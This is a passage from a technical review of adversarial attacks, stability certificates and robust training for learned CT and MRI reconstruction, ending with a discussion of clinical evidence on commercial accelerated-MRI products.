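| Method | PSNR under attack (dB) | Fall in PSNR (dB) | PSNR in region under local attack (dB) | Fall in region (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 25.2 | 5.2 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
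| Total variation | 25.2 | 6.4 | 22.7 | 9.1 |
| Learned gradient descent | 21.1 | 13.4 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| iRadonMap | 18.0 | 16.0 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| U-Net | 18.4 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 16.2 |
| Learned primal-dual | 9.5 | 26.3 | 18.3 | 17.6 |

At a perturbation limit of 5%, the average PSNR of learned primal-dual, the most accurate method on clean data, fell to 0.4 dB, so its images were useless. But the measurements computed from those images still matched the perturbed data with a PSNR of 28.7 dB, slightly higher than for filtered back-projection, so checking an image against the data would not have revealed the failure.

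### Attacks on one region

A radiologist would probably notice if the whole image were ruined. A local change is more dangerous because the rest of the image still looks trustworthy.

Gandikota and colleagues used a classifier that labels lung nodules as benign or malignant to guide their local attack. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label of the reconstructed nodule. An ordinary classifier's label can change without any visible change in the image, so they used a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. A mask confined the perturbation mostly to measurements from rays that pass through the nodule.

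The attack changed the label in all 100 test images for each of the six methods, including total variation and filtered back-projection. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of only about 0.2% of the measurements' range. Outside the region, the PSNR of total variation fell by just 0.05 dB. The study concludes that classical and learned methods are similarly affected. This is true for changed labels, but PSNR inside the region fell more in the learned reconstructions.

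For MRI, by contrast, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson produced severe local artefacts in total-variation images, and the same attack was less effective against networks. Neither result is surprising, since the theorems on false details also apply to classical methods.

### Inserting a chosen detail

Buğday and colleagues attacked pretrained U-Nets and VarNets on fastMRI scans to make them add a detail chosen in advance. Their program reconstructs a scan, draws a short white line in the centre of the image, and searches for a perturbation that makes the network produce the altered image. The search minimises the mean squared distance between the network's output and the altered image within a small mask, plus the mean squared distance between the output and the original reconstruction outside it. The attack does not need the true image, and any other detail could replace the line.

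The perturbation changes only the real parts of the k-space data, each by at most 10⁻⁶. The search takes 150 steps of 10⁻⁷. The next table gives the average change, relative to the size of the image, in the zero-filled image and in the network's reconstruction.

| Network and data | Change in zero-filled image | Change in reconstruction | SSIM of reconstructions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
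| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Raw k-space values are very small, so a budget of 10⁻⁶ allows changes far larger than a millionth of the signal. The Fourier transform preserves norms, so the 1% to 2% changes in the zero-filled image in the table require changes of at least 1% to 2% of the data norm. Since no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶, the root-mean-square k-space value can be at most about 10⁻⁴. With several coils, the relative change in the data may be considerably larger, because combining the coils into one magnitude image hides part of it. The attack is thus comparable in size to scanner noise, since thermal noise in the running example is 2.4% of the image norm.

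The same scale casts doubt on one of the study's measures of success. The search objective was almost always 10⁻⁸ or less, which Buğday and colleagues take as a sign that the attack worked. If the images have the same units as the data, though, a typical squared pixel value is no more than about 10⁻⁸, so even a poor match could give a value that small. The change of 0.76 for the U-Net on brain scans is also much larger than a short line should cause. The researchers describe distortions far beyond the line, some of which resembled brain folds or altered the shape of the knee joint. The study is therefore better evidence that these networks are unstable than that an attacker can control exactly what the networks add to an image.

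As printed, the algorithm clips the real parts of the perturbed data to between 0 and 1 during the search. This would set every negative real part to 0, so the step is worth checking in the code before repeating the experiment.

Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone could easily cause such hallucinations, but they report no test with random noise of the same size. Such noise barely affected the networks in the knee tests by Genzel and colleagues. Buğday and colleagues also did not attack a classical method, so their results do not show that networks are less stable than classical methods.

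They used total variation to look for hallucinations by measuring how much its image differed from the network's. The differences were about the same with and without an attack, so PSNR, SSIM and similar scores could not reveal which scans had been attacked. One likely reason is that the two methods' images differ by more than a small detail even without an attack. Another may be that both methods can reconstruct the same false detail, as they did with the false ellipses, and comparing the images cannot expose a detail they share.

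### Norms, baselines and noise in training

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured the size of the perturbations. Genzel and colleagues limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm, to at most 2.5% of the data norm for knees. The CT study limited the change in each measurement to a percentage of the measurement range. If the root-mean-square measurement is a third of that range, the study's limits of 1%, 2.5% and 5% allow perturbations of up to 3%, 7.5% and 15% of the data norm, all larger than the maximum for knees.

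For MRI, a limit based on the largest value is even looser, because a few samples at the centre of k-space are far larger than the rest. In the running example, the largest sample is 80. A limit of 1% of that value lets each number change by 0.8, which is 80 times the standard deviation of the noise. The total perturbation can then have a norm of 181, almost twice that of the image.

Comparisons also depend on the baseline. Total variation looks stable when tested only on perturbations designed for networks, but less stable when the attack is computed through its own solver. A high weight on the regulariser also makes total variation more stable, but the reconstruction loses detail.

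The sampling pattern affects both kinds of method. Genzel and colleagues replaced radial lines in k-space with the parallel lines of the fastMRI challenge. Line-shaped artefacts then appeared in the images from both total variation and a network, even though the new pattern contained more samples (23% instead of 17%).

The last factor is noise in the training data. Genzel and colleagues trained the same unrolled network with and without added noise on handwritten digits. When trained without noise, the network's error grew very rapidly once the worst-case perturbation reached about 15% of the data norm. Training on real scans, which contain noise, does not necessarily prevent this. In a typical MRI dataset, researchers compute the target image from a complete scan and then delete part of that scan to get the network's input. Any noise in the input is also in the target, so the network learns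 to reproduce it, as if the data were noise-free. The pretrained networks attacked by Buğday and colleagues were trained on fastMRI, a dataset of this kind.

The unstable CT networks had been trained on data with simulated photon noise, so noise in the training data does not fully explain why some networks are stable and others are not. There is no reliable general ranking of learned and classical methods. The MRI results show that a network can be more accurate than total variation and no less stable, at least against the attacks tried so far, but the CT results show that high accuracy on realistic noisy data is not evidence of stability.

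### Training against the worst perturbation

A developer can include attacks in the training instead of looking for a proof. Raj and colleagues train a reconstruction network f to minimise the average of

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖²

where δ is the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage to that scan. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean data. The number λ sets the weight of the second.

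Finding the perturbation δ by gradient ascent for every scan in every round of training would take too long, so a second network learns to produce it. This attacking network receives the measurements and learns to increase the error of f, while f learns to withstand the perturbations. Training begins with clean data alone, because attacks on an untrained network are meaningless and can make training diverge.

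The method comes with a theorem for linear reconstruction maps. It assumes that the image components are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that one common perturbation is added to all scans. In directions where A has a large singular value, the optimal map inverts A exactly. In the m directions with the smallest singular values S₁, …, Sₘ, it multiplies the data by the same limited factor:

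q = (S₁ + … + Sₘ) / (S₁² + … + Sₘ² + λε²/(1 + λ))

No direction has a larger factor, so q is the Lipschitz constant of the map. For the two-pixel scanner with A = diag(1, 0.01) and λ = 1, the formula gives:

| Training budget ε | Lipschitz constant | Share of the second pixel's true value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.5 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 67 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0% |

The two-image inequality requires this trade-off. In this linear case, training against attacks does produce a certificate, because anyone can calculate q from the trained matrix. In a check with 10 measurements and 20 unknowns, a trained linear network differed from the formula by 2.4%.

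The theorem does not extend to deep networks, whose robustness is known only for the perturbations someone has tested. Attacks on the finished network should therefore be stronger than those used in training, with more steps, new starting points and perturbations measured in other norms.

Raj and colleagues tested deep networks on handwritten digits and small photographs of faces, but not on medical images. The network trained against attacks had the lowest error under attack in all the comparisons, including one with a network trained to bring each layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1. On unperturbed data, it was also more accurate when the measurements were random Gaussian, but the methods were about equally accurate when the measurement operator was less well-conditioned.

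This gain without a loss of accuracy may not carry over to MRI, where adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data in the comparison with SMUG. Stability can also conflict with detecting small lesions. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* uses attacks for nearly the opposite purpose, to find small features that the network fails to show and train it to be more sensitive to them.

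### Jittering

Jittering means adding fresh random noise to the measurements in every round of training. It adds almost no training time because it doesn't require an attack, whereas a ten-step attack on every scan requires about ten extra passes through the network.

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel analyse it in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*. They prove that jittering of the right strength gives the best worst-case error for linear denoising. Here A is the identity, the true signals lie in a known subspace, and the estimator is a matrix. In high dimensions, the main idea fits into a short calculation. The estimator projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor α. If the signal has norm 1 and the noise within the subspace has norm s, the error is about

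√((1 − α)² + s²α²)

The worst perturbation of norm ε points in the direction of this error and increases it by αε. Ordinary training doesn't account for this increase and gives α = 1/(1 + s²). Training with jitter of norm j within the subspace lowers α to 1/(1 + s² + j²). For any ε below 1, the best α against the worst perturbation is positive and no larger than the α from ordinary training, so some value of j produces it.

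For s = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, ordinary training gives α = 0.96, with an error of 0.196 without an attack and 0.677 under the worst perturbation. Training with jitter of norm 0.36 gives α = 0.85, the factor that minimizes the linear denoiser's worst-case error. This lowers the worst-case error by only 4%, to 0.652, and raises the error without an attack by 15%, to 0.225.

Deep networks can lose more accuracy when they are made robust, as in the deblurring tests by Evangelista and colleagues and the small-text experiment by Colbrook and colleagues.

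Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel also trained U-Nets for denoising, deblurring and accelerated MRI, and jittering clearly improved their worst-case robustness. A linear example shows one reason why jittering can still be suboptimal outside denoising. Suppose A has singular values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, and the developer wants L = 5. In a direction with singular value S, the map from the theorem by Raj and colleagues multiplies the data by 1/S if that is at most 5, and by 5 otherwise. Jittering with standard deviation 0.1 also gives L = 5 when the image components have variance 1, but it multiplies the data by S/(S² + 0.1²), which is only about 1 when S = 0.01.

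| Singular value | Share of true value kept with limited factor | Share kept with jittering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 1% |

Both maps have the same Lipschitz constant, but jittering also weakens a direction that the scanner measures well enough to invert safely.

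## Checking the assumptions before use on a scanner

A certificate applies to a mathematical map, so a reviewer has to check that this map matches the program the hospital runs and the scanner that supplies its data. The reviewer should check the forward operator first, because a large error in it can make the bound useless even if the software is perfect.

| Step | What to check | Evidence to request |
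|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward operator | Raw scans of a test object with known contents, and their distance from the predicted data |
| 2 | Scan protocol | The sampling patterns, coils, resolutions and noise levels that the proof covers, with a constant for each |
| 3 | Reconstruction program | Software version and weights, stopping rule, number format, and sample count if the method averages over noise |
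| 4 | Other processing | Every step between the raw data and the displayed image, with its Lipschitz constant |
| 5 | Results in patients | Counts of false and missed findings, checked against complete scans |

### Errors in the forward operator

If the true operator is A + E, the scanner records Ax + Ex + e. The unmodelled term Ex acts as an extra perturbation, so

‖f(Ax + Ex + e) − f(Ax)‖ ≤ L(‖Ex‖ + ‖e‖)

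Suppose L = 5, the data have a norm of 100, and the predicted data are wrong by 1%. Then Ex has a norm of 1 and can change the image by up to 5, ten times the norm of the 5 × 5 lesion. To keep this bound below the lesion's norm of 0.5, the prediction error must be below 0.1%. The compressed-sensing error bound is even more sensitive. With ρ = 0.5, it allows an error of about 40 in the running MRI example. A local certificate may not apply, because Ex and the noise together must fit within its budget. Repeating the scan and averaging reduces the noise but not Ex.

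Coil sensitivities are one source of such errors. If every sensitivity map in the running example is 1% too low, Ex has a norm of up to 0.96, and the bound allows a change of 4.8. In practice, the image is only about 1% too bright, which is harmless. Errors that differ from coil to coil can leave faint copies of the anatomy in the wrong place, but the bound is the same for both kinds of error.

Many programs estimate the sensitivity maps from the centre of k-space in the same scan. Noise then changes the operator inside f as well as the data, and a proof for a fixed A does not cover that. For a μ-strongly convex regulariser, the earlier stability argument can be extended. Let x₁ and x₂ be reconstructions of the same data y with operators A₁ and A₂, and let E now be the difference between the two operators. Then

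‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖Ex₁‖/(2√μ) + ‖Eᴴ(A₁x₁ − y)‖/μ

With μ = 0.01 and maps that differ by 1%, the first term is at most 4.8. If the remaining data misfit is 8.8, as large as the thermal noise of 15 coils, the second term can add another 8.8. A certificate of L = 5 for fixed maps would not account for this second term.

Patient motion can cause larger errors. If neighbouring pixels in the running example differ by 0.02 in root mean square, a shift of one pixel changes the image by 0.02 × 320 = 6.4 in norm. A patient who moves by one pixel halfway through the scan therefore changes the later measurements by up to 6.4, and L = 5 allows the reconstructed image to change by up to 32. Heckel and colleagues also mention trajectory errors, in which the scanner samples slightly different k-space positions from those planned.

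In CT, beam hardening makes the true operator nonlinear. An X-ray beam contains photons of many energies, and the body absorbs the low-energy ones more strongly, so the rest of the beam penetrates more easily. Suppose tissue attenuates half of the photons at 0.23 per centimetre and the other half at 0.17. A linear model based on the average predicts a line integral of 4.00 for 20 cm of tissue, but the detector measures 3.83, 4.3% less. For 10 cm the error is 2.2%, so rescaling the data by a fixed factor cannot correct both. Scanners usually correct for beam hardening in water-like tissue, which leaves errors mainly around bone and metal.

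These sizes are only illustrations, so a reviewer needs measurements from the scanner in question. A close match between the reconstruction and the patient's data does not show that Ex is small, because a single-coil reconstruction can fit any set of samples perfectly. A test object with known contents avoids this problem, although it does not move like a patient.

In *Solving Inverse Problems with Model Mismatch using Untrained Neural Networks*, Guan, Iqbal and colleagues (2024) trained an unrolled network for deblurring with one blur filter, then slightly changed the filter in its data-consistency steps. The typical operator error was about 0.9% of the filter's largest value (a PSNR of 40.9 dB), but the image got clearly worse as the error accumulated over eight iterations. This is a single non-medical example, and relative to the data, the error may have been larger than 0.9%.

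Their remedy adds a small network that estimates the missing term Ex. The program fits this network's weights to each new set of measurements while reconstructing the image. They prove that the method converges under certain conditions, but a stability certificate would also have to bound how much the fitted weights change when the measurements change.

### A changed sampling pattern

The forward operator A also changes when a hospital selects another acceleration or sampling pattern. The strong-convexity bound 1/(2√μ) keeps the same value because it holds for every linear A, but a bound computed for one unrolled network is generally valid only for the A used to compute it, because A appears in every data-consistency step.

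The proof for MnM-MOL depends on a monotone condition that can fail under a new sampling pattern. Suppose λ = 1 and the learned map F has a slope of −0.3 along one k-space component. If the scanner samples that component, the data term adds 1, and the total slope of 0.7 satisfies the condition. If the new pattern skips that component, the total slope is −0.3 and the condition fails.

The measurements may contain less information about a lesion even when L stays the same. With an eight-fold pattern that keeps the central 4% of lines, the norm of the 5 × 5 lesion's trace falls from about 0.35 to 0.26, so exact recovery requires L ≥ 1.9 instead of L ≥ 1.4. A network with L = 1.5 could meet the two-image limit at four-fold acceleration, but at eight-fold it must have an error of at least 0.055 on one of the two images.

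Protocols often change in several ways at once. Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, give the settings for a hip examination with and without Deep Resolve Boost:

| Setting | Conventional | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel-imaging factor | 2 | 3 |
| Number of averages | 2 | 1 |
| Acquired resolution (mm) | 0.44 × 0.63 | 0.24 × 0.27 |
| Acquisition time (min:s) | 3:03 | 2:03 |

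The smaller pixels each contain less than a quarter as much tissue, and the scanner has less time to measure them. Noise is therefore much stronger relative to the signal, so the developer would have to recalculate the noise budget as well as the constant.

### The program that runs on the scanner

If the certificate is for a fixed point or minimiser, the reviewer should ask for the final step size or gradient norm from every test scan, and ask what happens when the program reaches its iteration or time limit.

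If the method averages over random noise, the reviewer needs the number of samples and the failure probability. Even a failure probability of 0.1% per slice could mean about one invalid certificate a day on a scanner that produces 1,200 slices a day.

Rounding matters if the program uses 16-bit numbers to save time. This format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a value by up to 0.05%, and an image of norm 96 by up to 0.047 in norm. If the program rounds the image once in each of eight iterations and later steps do not enlarge the errors, the total error can reach 0.38, three quarters of the lesion's norm. Rounding inside the denoiser adds more, although typical errors partly cancel. With 32-bit numbers, each rounding changes the image by less than 0.00001, which matters only if later steps amplify it greatly.

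Data scaling is easier to overlook. Many programs divide the measurements by their largest value s, run the network g and multiply the result by s. If s were fixed, this would not affect the Lipschitz constant. But s comes from the scan, so a perturbation can change it. Suppose g has constant L and returns a black image for zero data. Near a given scan, the complete program then has a constant of at most

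L(1 + 2‖y‖/s)

In the running example, ‖y‖ is at most 96 and s is 80, so a certificate of 5 for the network becomes 17 for the program.

Processing after the reconstruction can also enlarge differences. Clipping pixel values and taking the magnitude of a complex image do not, but a sharpening filter that triples the finest detail can raise a bound from 5 to 15. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve Boost* page, users can choose among three denoising strengths and combine the product with Deep Resolve Sharp, a companion tool, and with a technique that records several slices at once. A proof would need a constant for each denoising strength, another for Deep Resolve Sharp, and a different forward operator for slices recorded together.

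### Does a certificate make the system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue, mainly about classifiers, that certified robustness does not yet make AI systems secure. A certificate proves that no small change to the input can alter the label, but the label may already be wrong. An input that an attacker has altered can also receive a certificate. They describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75 and can therefore certify every input, even though its labels are useless.

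This argument also applies to reconstruction. A stability certificate limits only how much measurement errors can change the reconstructed image, so a program that always returns the same image of a healthy knee is perfectly stable.

Another of their objections, that a certificate for one norm may cover little in another, applies only in part. For the 51,200 numbers in the running example, a Euclidean budget of 2.26 covers every perturbation that changes each number by at most 2.26/√51,200, or 0.01. A classifier's certificate guarantees nothing outside its budget, whereas a global Lipschitz bound still holds for larger perturbations but is looser. With the earlier limit of 0.05 per number, L = 5 allows the image to change by up to 57.

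Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search for a damaging input. This is less of a concern for a global L, which is the same for every scan and gives no information about a particular patient's data.

More broadly, they worry that users will trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other safeguards. They argue this without a study of users, but it is plausible for hospitals, where few buyers could check a proof. They recommend explaining what the size of a certificate means in practice. In imaging, a developer can do this by comparing the certified change with the norm of a small lesion.

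Software quality is also a problem, since Cullen and colleagues describe most certification projects as far from ready for deployment. They cite differential privacy, a method that adds noise to published statistics to protect individuals. When researchers examined how programs implemented the theory, they found attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic. The code that computes a reconstruction certificate needs the same kind of review.

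### Evidence from commercial MRI reconstruction

In the Deep Resolve Boost study that Iagaru and colleagues cite, Hakim and colleagues (*American Journal of Neuroradiology*, 2026) found new artefacts in 84.8% of accelerated sequences. Compared with standard scans, image quality was the same or better in 95.7% of them, but artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Anatomical boundaries were less clear in the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes resembled disease.

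The percentages do not show how many artefacts the network caused, because a shorter scan also changes the data, and the patient may move between scans.

Bosbach and colleagues report a more specific failure in a 30-year-old man with hip pain. The accelerated images falsely showed cartilage separating from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect across at least 11 consecutive images, while the conventional images showed an intact joint. They treat the conventional scan as the truth, but its larger pixels could have hidden a fine defect. A single case also cannot show how often such errors occur.

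Other studies are more favourable. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients without knowing which were accelerated. The accelerated scans took about half as long, and their rated quality was no lower. But even if none of the 26 patients had a false lesion, the true rate of patients with false lesions could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

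Readers may also disagree about what has improved. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two readers generally found the learned reconstructions of the eye sockets sharper. For some sequences, one reader thought the learned reconstructions showed internal tissue structure better, while the other thought they showed it worse. Neither reader's confidence in detecting abnormalities changed significantly.

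*Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) likewise examined whether scans accelerated up to four-fold retain their diagnostic quality. Such studies are necessary, but they cannot establish a worst-case bound. A reviewer can ask the developer to delete samples from complete scans and reconstruct both versions, which separates the effect of the network from that of a second scan. Tests with the real accelerated protocol are still necessary, because deleting samples does not reproduce its other settings.

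Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that lesions can appear or disappear at very high acceleration and urge radiologists and health systems to evaluate these tools critically. Siemens Healthineers tells users to choose scan settings carefully and to learn how denoising and data consistency can change how artefacts look.

The 26-patient study describes Deep Resolve as cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but clearance is no substitute for a certificate. To get clearance, a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which does not require a proven stability bound. It is unclear whether any commercial reconstruction product has a certificate, so a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer.
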